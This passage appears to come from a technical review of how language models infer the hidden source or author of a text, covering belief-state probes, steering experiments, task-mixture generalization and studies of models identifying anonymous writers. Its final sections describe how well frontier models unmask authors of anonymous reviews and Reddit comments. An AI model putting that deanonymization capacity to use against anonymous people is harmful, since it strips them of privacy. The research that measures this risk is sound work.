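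The other control was trained on steered text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven values. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and an accuracy of 0.52 when tested on documents from the ring, so most of the main student's success came from recognising how each direction affects the text. Learning the ring added only about 0.08 to the $R^2$.

Because the variable switches, only the part of a document before the first switch resembles the output of one fixed source. The two steered students did equally well on this part, as expected, since knowing which value follows which does not help until the first switch. This part lasts about 20 tokens on average, and Jerpelea estimates that each token provides 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, or one to two nats in total. That is too little to test whether the posterior weight of a source approaches 1 over a long text.

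Jerpelea also asked whether the student had arranged the eight values themselves in a ring. Averaging the student's activations for each value produced a neat ring in the right order. But activations just after a switch still carry traces of the previous value, which is always a neighbour, and these traces alone would produce a ring. Using only tokens from before the first switch removed the ring from the two main dimensions of variation, though a weaker one remained in other dimensions. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight values on a circle, the true order fitted the student's activations best, but it ranked in the middle for both controls.

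The text is only approximately natural. In one excerpt, a game "will keep a relaxing feeling with a definite imperative aim". Still, the experiment is evidence that a network can pick up a hidden variable from weak statistical traces while learning everything else about a language.

### Reading a belief and changing it

If a linear map recovers a belief on new data, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the network may not use it to make its predictions. Shai and colleagues said they had not tested whether it does, Ray and colleagues report no such test on their mixture, and Jerpelea ran no causal experiments.

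A failed readout is weak evidence too. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves their second process perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. The shape of the activations can also mislead. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that several features can span a triangle or a similar shape because each covers a different part of one variable, without the network representing a belief spread over several possibilities.

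Testing whether a network uses the belief encoded in its activations requires an *intervention*, in which the experimenter changes the activations to encode a different belief and checks whether the predictions change accordingly. If the source is known, the experimenter also knows what the new prediction should be. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran this test on the Mess3 network of Shai and colleagues. They compared ordinary linear regression, ridge regression (which penalizes large weights), and a method that searches directly for directions that have the right effect when changed.

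| How the directions were found | Squared error in reading the belief | Squared error of predictions after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression read the belief most accurately by far, but steering with it had almost no effect on the output. Ridge regression was about 40 times worse at reading the belief but about 100 times better at steering.

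The reason lies in how regression distributes its weights. Along each independent direction of variation $v$ in the activations, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(v,f)}{\mathrm{var}(v)+\lambda/n},$$

where $f$ is the target, $n$ the number of samples and $\lambda$ the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose the network relies on a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target. Another direction, which the network ignores, has a variance of only 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10. To raise the readout by 1, the smallest possible change to the activations moves them by 0.1 along the ignored direction and by only 0.005 along the one that matters, so the prediction hardly changes. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become 0.495 and 0.001, and the same intervention moves the activations by about 2 along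 the direction that matters.

In the Mess3 network, more than 90% of the squared weight in the ordinary readout lay on one direction with almost no variance. Emneby and colleagues had already used every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so a larger sample would not have helped. Testing the readout on new data did not reveal the problem.

Their result supports the claim that networks use beliefs, because the Mess3 network does contain directions that encode the belief and control the predictions. But the most accurate readout does not find those directions, so a high $R^2$ does not show that a readout has found the right ones. The $R^2$ of 0.985 for the map of Ray and colleagues is therefore evidence about what the activations contain, but not about which parts of them affect the predictions. Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, a pretrained language model, when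 they tried to change the birth year it gave for a person. Steering with ordinary regression had no more effect than doing nothing, and even the best direction only about halved the error.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the finding to open language models not trained on such processes. When the prompt contains data from a hidden Markov model, the activations linearly encode the belief state, and interventions indicate that this part of the activations affects the predictions.

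Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, intervened in small transformers trained on two agents that respond to each other's output. They replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, leaving its belief about the other unchanged. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the correct new ones. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions, so the network was not just switching between memorised cases. The method did not work for every process they tried. Their data also resemble a play with two speakers more than a mixture, since both agents are active throughout and the network never has to infer which one is the source.

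None of these interventions changed the posterior weight of a source in a mixture. Ray and colleagues' network would be a natural place to try this change, because the theory gives an exact prediction. If an experimenter lowers the weight of source 1 from 0.9 to 0.1 and keeps the beliefs within each source fixed, the probability of the next token $x$ should change from $0.9\,P_1(x)+0.1\,P_2(x)$ to $0.1\,P_1(x)+0.9\,P_2(x)$.

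How quickly the network recovers from the intervention would be just as informative. The intervention shifts the log-odds by 4.4 nats, so a network that carries the weight forward from token to token would need about 44 tokens, at 0.1 nats each, to recover. A transformer that recalculates the weight from the original text at every position would recover at the next token.

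## Many sources: separate representations or shared features

Most of the mixtures in these experiments had between two and eight sources, few enough for a small network to store each one. The web has many millions of writers. A network that can't store them all could still predict well by storing what they have in common, but it would then have no separate representation of most individual writers. Networks trained on large bags of coins did something similar when they learned to estimate a bias, although writers differ in many more ways than coins, which vary only in bias.

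### From a list of tasks to a continuum

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of up to about a million sources. Each source, which they call a task, is a list $w$ of eight numbers that they drew at random before training. A sequence has 16 pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a random list of eight numbers and $y$ is $w\cdot x$ plus noise. The task stays the same throughout a sequence, and the network has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs.

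A predictor that knows the $M$ training tasks should estimate $w$ by averaging them under their posterior weights:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i\,w_i,\qquad \rho_i\propto\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\,(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $j$ runs over the earlier pairs. This is the *memorizing predictor*. The *generalizing predictor* assumes that $w$ could be any list of eight numbers, with a Gaussian prior. Its best estimate comes from ridge regression on the pairs in the sequence, so it doesn't need to store any tasks.

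The two predictors differ most on unfamiliar sources. Suppose a bag holds coins that land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and someone then flips a new coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The memorizing predictor never gives heads a probability above 0.75, no matter how many flips it is given, so in the long run its average log loss is about 0.07 nats per flip above the minimum. Under Laplace's rule, which generalizes to every bias, the predicted probability of heads approaches 0.9.

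Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, with nearly optimal performance on the training tasks and poor performance on new ones. With more tasks, they came closer to ridge regression. To find where this change happened, Raventós and colleagues trained the networks on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra training moved networks with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks towards the memorizing predictor, but moved those with 32,768 or more towards ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss.

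A network might also seem to generalize if it remembered its training tasks only approximately. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the memorizing predictor with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The networks still outperformed this predictor. They also did as well as ridge regression on tasks halfway between two training tasks, once the number of training tasks was above the threshold.

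The threshold rose only from about 16,000 to about 65,000 tasks as the length of $w$ grew from 8 to 32 numbers. The number of tasks needed to cover the space evenly grows exponentially with that length, so the networks must have learned the form of the problem from a sparse sample. If writers are like these tasks, a network could learn how people vary without seeing every kind of person. But these tasks all share one simple formula, which may not be true of writers.

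### Loss against complexity

The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, so it is puzzling that a network would ever settle on the other one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this by a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat training itself as a kind of Bayesian inference between the two strategies, with a prior that favours the simpler one. The network's prediction is then a blend of the two predictors, in which the log-odds of the memorizing predictor are

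$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is the generalizing predictor's loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing each predictor's code and data as far as they can. The memorizing predictor's data include every training task, so $K_M$ grows with the number of tasks, while $K_G$ doesn't.

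The complexity term dominates early in training, so the network generalizes first. Evidence for the memorizing predictor then grows with $N$, and the network may switch to it and lose its ability to handle new tasks. Adding tasks delays the switch because a longer list of tasks is more complex and also resembles the continuum more closely, which reduces $\Delta L$. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the complexity term and halves $\Delta L$, the switch takes $4^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ times as long, or 16 times if $\alpha$ is 0.5.

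Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on the regression problem, a classification problem, and urns that each contain a different mix of coloured balls. They fitted only the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using some checkpoints from 11 training runs, then predicted the networks' outputs at the remaining checkpoints. Over 72 combinations of settings, the predictions had a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. For classification, they agreed with the network 92% of the time on average.

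This is strong evidence about behaviour in these settings, but the formula was not meant to describe the networks' internal workings. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that a predictor's compressed size is only a rough guide to how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement.

In their experiments, wider networks memorized more, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell exponentially with width. Raventós and colleagues likewise found a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, in a smaller network. A large language model might therefore store many more individual sources than these small networks can. Some sources are much more common than others in web text, so a model could well store Shakespeare individually and treat most forum users as points in a continuum. Neither study tested this, because all their sources were equally common.

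The two groups disagree about what happens when the number of tasks is very large. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks still drifted slowly towards memorizing. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggest how both could be right. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ different Markov chains with ten states each and found two thresholds.

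Below the lower threshold, the network memorizes the chains without first learning to predict new ones well. Between the two thresholds, it generalizes for a while and then memorizes. The length of the generalizing period is roughly proportional to the inverse square of $K$'s distance from the upper threshold. Above the upper threshold, the network seems unable to store and retrieve any of the chains reliably, and it keeps generalizing however long training lasts. A slow drift would then be a sign that the network is still below its upper threshold.

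Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits involved. The network generalizes using a form of induction head that averages over what followed every earlier occurrence of the current state. It memorizes by pooling all the transitions in the sequence into a representation of the chain, which later parts of the network use to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities. One circuit does this for all the chains, so a network can memorize every source without having separate machinery for each.

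The two strategies can also coexist in one network. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define a source's *task vector* as the average activation after a long text from that source, minus the average over all sources. Midway through a sequence from a familiar source, the activations are close to an average of the task vectors, weighted approximately by the posterior weights. For unfamiliar sources, the network uses other directions that are nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. These directions appear only when training includes enough different sources.

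Such an average can hold separate posterior weights for only a limited number of sources. Yan and colleagues' small networks have a 128-dimensional residual stream, in which at most 129 task vectors can be arranged so that every average corresponds to exactly one set of weights. With a thousand sources, many different sets of weights would produce the same activations, so the network has to use something the sources share.

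### Traits instead of authors

Suppose writers differ in ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether they are British, formal or hostile. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. A network that treats each combination as a separate source needs 1,023 numbers for its posterior weights (the last one follows because they sum to 1). If the traits are independent, ten probabilities are enough. For example, if a writer is British with probability 0.9, formal with probability 0.2 and hostile with probability 0.5, the probability of an informal, hostile Briton is $0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.36$. With 20 traits, independence reduces the count from more than a million to 20.

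The traits have to be independent among writers, and they have to stay independent as the text provides evidence. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give the exact condition for data with $N$ parts, each with its own hidden states. For every token $x$, the matrix that describes the generator must be a tensor product:

$$T^{(x)}=T^{(x)}_1\otimes T^{(x)}_2\otimes\cdots\otimes T^{(x)}_N.$$

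In a mixture, only one source is active, so the sources' matrices lie along the diagonal. Here all the parts are active at once, as a writer's traits are. If part $n$ has $d_n$ hidden states, a joint belief about all the parts needs $\prod_n d_n-1$ numbers, while separate beliefs need only $\sum_n(d_n-1)$.

To find out which of these a network learns, Shai and colleagues ran five processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Three were versions of Mess3. At each step, they combined the five outputs into a single token, one of 432, so the network never received the outputs separately. A joint belief would need $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, and separate beliefs would need $5\times2=10$. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. A joint representation would have needed 135 to account for the same share.

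The network also kept the parts in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When Shai and colleagues varied one part at a time, they counted a total of 14 dimensions across the five parts, while all the parts together occupied 12. The results were similar in a network with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint representation, so lack of space did not cause the separation. They were also similar when the processes formed a chain, each depending on the outputs of those before it, since such a chain still satisfies the tensor-product condition.

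Evidence in ordinary text often violates the condition. Suppose a tenth of writers are doctors and, independently, a tenth have a heart condition. Only writers with at least one of these traits use the word "tachycardia", and they all use it equally often. Once the word appears, each trait has a probability of 53%, and the writer must have at least one of them. Separate estimates for the two traits omit this constraint, so combining them as if they were independent gives a 22% chance that the writer has neither.

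Shai and colleagues created a similar problem by replacing some tokens with random ones. The input doesn't show which tokens were replaced, so a network's beliefs about the five parts should become correlated. At every noise level tested, the networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise, they stayed near ten. At higher levels, they later expanded into more dimensions, which recovered some of the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards representing the parts separately, even when this makes their predictions worse.

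*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a related order of learning in a different setting. When training tasks vary, networks first learn what the tasks have in common and then learn their distinct components much faster.

Applied to authors, these results suggest that a network represents a writer as a point in a space of traits, not as a separate entry. Persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits, are based on the same idea. Representing traits separately gives some prior weight to characters that never appear in the training text. If three independent traits each occur in a tenth of writers, their combination has a prior weight of one in a thousand, even if no writer in the corpus has all three. In a list of authors, a character missing from the list would have a prior weight of zero.

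If a persona is a collection of correlated propensities, each of its traits has to provide evidence about the others. For example, suppose half of all writers are rude, half are careless, and 80% of the rude ones are careless. Learning that a writer is rude should raise the probability of carelessness from 0.5 to 0.8, but a network with entirely separate estimates would leave it at 0.5. The noise experiment suggests that a network may learn the separate traits first and the connections between them later, if the connections improve its predictions enough.

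A mixture with an explicit list of sources can have this kind of structure too. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) used 784 rectangles on a grid as sources. Each sequence was a set of random points from inside one rectangle. A linear readout followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, recovered the posterior weights of all 784 rectangles from the 128 numbers in a small transformer's final activations. With evenly spaced grid lines, the readout identified the right rectangle 87% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% of the time after 50.

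This is possible because the weights depend only on the number of points and the smallest box around them. After $n$ points, a rectangle that contains all of them has a posterior weight proportional to $1/(\text{width}\times\text{height})^n$, and every other rectangle has a weight of zero. The weight is therefore a product of a horizontal factor and a vertical one, so an observer can keep separate beliefs about 28 horizontal intervals and 28 vertical ones. In the two main dimensions of the activations, sequences from rectangles with similar positions lay close together. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the network keeps the horizontal and vertical beliefs separate, but as with the two running counts for coins, a readout for every source is not evidence that the network represents each one separately.

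### Shared features in pretrained models

Nobody knows the right list of traits for web text, so researchers either choose a candidate list or infer one from the network's activations. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang and colleagues chose topics. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model that describes each document as a blend of topics, such as 70% weather and 30% history. Each topic is a probability distribution over words. A document's source is then its blend, which can vary continuously. They fitted the topic model to two collections of text and trained a linear classifier to predict each document's blend from a language model's activations.

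The table gives the share of documents for which the classifier and the topic model agreed on the largest of 20 topics.

| Network | Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27% | 58% |
| BERT | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-2 | 61% | 87% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 63% | 87% |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time, but a classifier applied to a network with random weights scored 58%, which shows how much it can learn about a Wikipedia article's topic from the words alone. Training the network added 29 percentage points, and 41 points when Zhang and colleagues used 100 topics. Llama 2 did hardly better than GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, so even a small model seems to infer topics easily.

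In a control experiment with artificial documents, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on text from different topic models. A classifier worked well only on data from the topic model its network had been trained on, so the network had learned something about those topics beyond telling words apart. They proposed a document's author as a target for later work.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for simplices without choosing the features in advance. The simplices are triangles, like the one that contains the Mess3 beliefs, or tetrahedra, for beliefs about four alternatives. Levinson grouped the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by the directions they share, then fitted simplices to the activity of each group. He tested the method on a small transformer trained on the same kind of five-part data that Shai and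 colleagues used. The method found all five parts, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.61.

In Gemma, 13 groups of features looked enough like simplices to test further, as did three groups that Levinson had assembled at random as a control. The main test was whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the next token's probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. A group that fails may form a triangle without encoding a belief. Five of the 13 groups passed, near the corners, in the interior or in both places, and none of the random groups did. But this comparison is weak because there were only three random groups. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all three random ones would still fail about 29% of the time.

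The causal test was less successful. Levinson moved Gemma's activations towards one corner of a simplex, and another language model judged whether the resulting text matched a description of that corner. Most of the eight groups with clear enough descriptions for this test did no better than random groups. The eight scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36.

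Only one group both passed the prediction test and had a higher steering score than every random group. Its corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person writing. Even this case is doubtful, because the judging model could rarely recognise the second-person corner in unaltered text, and position in the triangle was a better predictor than a single feature only near the corners.

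The two groups that most resemble kinds of document both failed the prediction test. One seemed to distinguish instructions, promotional text and metadata, and the other seemed to distinguish levels of formality. Gemma may still represent these properties, since a single feature can encode the information without a triangle. Levinson regards the results as preliminary and notes that nobody has a data set with the reliable labels for these properties that a proper test would need.

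### Posterior weights without separate entries

When sources are few, these experiments support the claim that a network predicts as if it held posterior weights over them, and Yan and colleagues' task vectors support the stronger claim that its activations encode those weights. When sources are many, both claims have to be about a different set of sources, because the networks in the regression experiments predicted as if they were weighing every possible task rather than the tasks in their training data. A few running estimates can encode such weights. Even for small mixtures, these experiments don't support the strongest claim, that the network has separate circuitry for each source, because the memorizing circuit that Gibson and colleagues found handles all the chains.

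For pretrained language models, the evidence supports only the encoding of shared features, and it is much stronger for topics than for anything like a character. If authors are points in a space of traits, a prompt should be able to change one trait of a persona and leave the others nearly unchanged, except where the training text links them. A model that stored each author separately would instead tend to switch between complete sets of traits.

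## Inferring who is writing

A pretrained model that represents writers by their traits should revise its estimate of those traits by the right amount after each sentence it reads. Researchers can check whether the amount is right only on simple data such as coin flips. With prose, they can ask the model who wrote a text and count how often it answers correctly.

### Coherence on simple sequences

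In 2024, Falck and colleagues put 50 coin flips in a prompt, had a language model write another 25 or 100, and repeated this many times. Suppose 15 of the 50 flips are heads. By Laplace's rule, the next flip has a 16/52, or 31%, chance of being heads. An ideal predictor's continuations vary in how many heads they contain, but across all of them, the hundredth new flip is still heads 31% of the time. If the language model's average has drifted to 40% by that flip, it fails the test.

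A second test measured correlations within the continuations. An ideal predictor's continuation gradually settles on one bias, so a generated head makes later heads slightly more likely, by the same amount whether they come one flip later or fifty.

Over 25 flips, most of the models stayed within the range that a Bayesian reference model produced under the same sampling. GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent over 100 flips. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 clearly failed, while GPT-3.5 passed the main comparison but deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on sentences about imaginary patients, in which a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%.

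The continuations should also agree more closely as the prompt includes more flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, agreement improved too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt had few flips. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closest to the ideal. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips.

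They had expected some trouble with long continuations, because small risks add up. If a model has a 1% chance of straying from the task at each flip, it strays at least once in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian inference but argue that they worsen predictions only slightly. A transformer's prediction changes if the same coin flips arrive in a different order, which an ideal predictor would ignore. After 256 flips, the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 had a log loss on the next flip 0.020 bits higher than the ideal predictor's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. The larger model's predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequency of heads, especially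 in short sequences.

By the $1/(2L)$ rule, an ideal predictor that has seen 256 flips loses only 0.003 bits per flip from not knowing the coin's exact bias. The smaller model lost 0.020 bits per flip, which is what the ideal predictor would lose after about 36 flips, so the model used the long sequence rather inefficiently.

Both results can be true, because Chlon and colleagues scored single predictions on sequences from an outside source, while the coin failures in the earlier study mostly appeared when models extended their own output. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025), whose method assumes Bayesian behaviour, also cites evidence that models are only approximately Bayesian over long generated sequences. For personas, the evidence better supports the claim that a model infers the source of a text it reads than the claim that its own writing settles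 on each persona as often as the starting weights imply.

### A sudden change of source

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tracked a model's running estimate as its data changed. They gave Llama 3.2, a small open model, numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. They then gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, followed by numbers with a mean of 700.

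A predictor that assumed a single fixed source would have averaged all the numbers, so after 100 numbers from the new distribution, its estimate of the mean would have been only 336. Llama's estimate moved quickly to the new mean, which resembled the response of a predictor that allows for switches. Its predictions also became much more spread out after the jump and took about 300 tokens to narrow again, which suggests that uncertainty about the kind of data remained after the model's estimate had reached the new mean.

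The activations encode the estimate, and those for different means lie along a curve. When Sarfati and colleagues moved the activations in a straight line from one mean towards another, the predictions became too spread out along the way. Moving them along the curve mostly avoided this, which is evidence that the model uses the estimate to make its predictions.

### From traits to names

Writers differ in more than a mean and a spread, but a model can estimate their traits similarly. In 2023, Staab and colleagues used language models to infer personal attributes from people's forum posts. In 2024, Karvonen found that a language model trained on chess games encodes the players' skill. Skill helps predict moves, since a player who has just blundered is more likely to blunder again.

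A few traits together can identify one person, and in 2026 several journalists and bloggers found that models could name the writer of a text.

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper tested whether Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April, could identify her from her writing. Given 125 words from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian political comedy, the model named her as the most likely author. It also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her as the author of a fantasy novel. To check that the model wasn't using her account information, Piper used a private mode, repeated the test through Anthropic's API, and had a friend run it on another computer.

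Patrick Stevens, a much less well-known writer, reported the same result for his own writing in *Claude knows who you are*. His sample was about 290 words on a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which he had published almost nothing. The prompt also included a paragraph in his own words saying that Claude had identified him before, but that paragraph was not enough on its own to reveal who he was.

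The columnist Megan McArdle shortened passages of her writing until Opus 4.7 could no longer identify her. In the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?*, she says the model needed 1,441 words of an unpublished romance novel, 1,132 words of a science fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother.

The *'truesight (stylometry)' directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, includes similar reports about other writers and about Anthropic's later model Fable. "Truesight" is the informal name for the ability to infer who wrote a text. People are more likely to publish a striking success than a wrong guess, so these reports are weak evidence of how often models succeed.

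Claude did not identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names when she gave it passages they had written. Another user tried eight texts, and Claude got four wrong; the four right answers seemed to depend on subject matter. A reader of Piper's article suggested that Claude's training data might include her earlier guessing games, which would make her a good guess whenever somebody asks who wrote an essay. That could explain some of her results, but not those of Stevens or McArdle.

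### A systematic test

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models could identify the author of a text, using more than 18,000 texts. Each prompt contained one text and asked who wrote it, and the models had no list of candidates or web access. To prevent models from remembering the answer, the researchers used reviews whose authors had never been made public and texts that appeared after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

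| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% |
| Research papers (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| Reddit comments of at least 200 words | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% |
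| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% |

Guessing at random among the 3,342 conference reviewers would succeed about 0.03% of the time. The models' accuracy rates do not apply to people in general, because machine learning researchers publish a great deal online and the most active Reddit users contributed the most comments. When Desai and colleagues gave each Reddit user equal weight, Fable's accuracy fell from 31% to 24%. A detector also flagged half of the published journal reviews as AI-written, and models rarely named the person who wrote those reviews.

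Older models did much worse. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), GPT-4.1 listed 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles, with the help of a web search. The list included the true author for 1.2% of the articles.

A model also needs a link between a style and a name. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), small open models had to assign texts to authors identified only by anonymous labels. The best model was right 43% of the time with three authors, where guessing gives 33%, and 8% of the time with fifteen, where guessing gives 7%. Even a model that recognises every style should score about this low, because nothing in the prompt connects a label to a writer.

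### Prior weight as a share of the text

A language model's prior over who wrote a text weights each person by their share of the training corpus, rather than treating everyone alive as equally likely, because training samples passages of text and not people. A columnist whose work makes up one ten-millionth of the corpus has a prior weight of one in ten million. Somebody who has published a thousandth as much starts at one in ten billion, and somebody who has published nothing has no prior weight as an individual.

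Developers also influence these shares by choosing what to include. Fable named the author of 79% of comments in a Reddit forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may favour programming forums because they help models learn to code.

A prior of this kind explains why the same few names keep coming up. Suppose a text could be by either of two similar bloggers, one of whom has published 100 times as much as the other. The less prolific blogger starts 4.6 nats behind. If each token of that blogger's writing provides 0.01 nats of evidence on average, it takes 460 tokens to make the odds even. On a shorter text, the more prolific blogger is the better guess, unless work by little-known writers makes up a larger share of what users paste in than of the training text.

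The wrong guesses fit this pattern. For Piper's passages, ChatGPT and Gemini suggested well-known writers such as Matt Yglesias and Scott Alexander. When Piper tested a friend's messages from a private chat group, Claude named Piper herself and another member with an internet presence. A Finnish blogger found that Opus 4.7 ranked him first for each of five of his recent posts, but that its other guesses were always writers from his online community, and one of them appeared all five times. Another Finn in that community said Claude kept attributing his own writing to the blogger.

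The same thing happens with text by AI models. Fable nearly always recognised the company behind a text when it was written by an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model. But it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually gave an older model from the same company. A new source has little or no text in the training data, so the posterior weight goes to the most similar source that the data covers well.

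### Word counts and evidence rates

For any assumed prior, the log-odds formula gives the evidence rate implied by the word counts that Piper and McArdle reported. The table uses four tokens for every three words and shows the rate that would make the author as probable as all other candidates combined after that many words.

| Text | Words | Rate from a prior of one in ten million (nats per token) | Rate from a prior of one in a thousand |
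|---|---|---|---|
| Piper's column | 125 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| McArdle's eulogy | 124 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Piper's fantasy novel | about 500 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| McArdle's science fiction | 1,132 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| McArdle's romance | 1,441 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

The second prior is more realistic if the subject or the question has already narrowed the candidates to a group such as American opinion writers. Under either prior, fiction gives less evidence per token than the column or the eulogy. This makes sense because the two people mostly publish journalism, so the model was trained on little of their fiction.

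These figures show that the word counts are plausible, but they do not test the formula, because the prior and the evidence rate are both unknown. They probably also overstate the typical rate, because McArdle's lowest count for the eulogy came from the most revealing passage, and an author can be the top guess with much less than half of the posterior weight. To test the formula properly, one would record the probability of the right name after every hundred words and check whether the log-odds rise roughly in a straight line.

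Desai and colleagues found that longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Its failure on most of the long stories is harder to explain, because even at 0.01 nats per token, 4,000 words supply about 53 nats, more than enough to overcome a prior of one in a trillion.

This is probably because the formula assumes a predictor that has learned each author's statistics, and a network learns little about a writer who barely appears in its training text. The amount of a writer's work in the training text therefore affects both the prior weight and how accurately the network models the writer's habits. Only the second effect can explain failures on very long texts. Fable correctly attributed all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of the 71 by authors without a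 profile there.

Models can predict whose writing they will be able to identify. Desai and colleagues gave Fable only the names of the conference reviewers and asked it to rate its familiarity with each from 0 to 3. Fable then correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3, and none of the reviews by people it had rated 0.

### Subject or style

A model could name an author by knowing who works on a subject, without recognising anyone's prose. This explains much of models' success with research papers. Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers that a detector classed as human-written. When asked who works on the problem, it named one of the authors for 12% of the papers if given five keywords, and for 53% if given the title and abstract. It named one for 76% when given the full text and asked who wrote it.

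The subject of a journal review reveals little about who wrote it. Opus named the reviewer 2.0% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and 28.4% of the time from the review itself. But the reviewer's choice of content can also help identify them, such as which earlier work they think the paper should have cited. Fable identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own papers and 17% of those who did not.

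Paraphrasing separates style from content more directly. Desai and colleagues had Gemini rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. Opus's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on private reviews contributed by six researchers, and from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments. On papers it fell only from 35% to 31%. If the rewriting removed most of the style, then style accounted for more than half of the successes on the reviews but about a tenth of those on papers.

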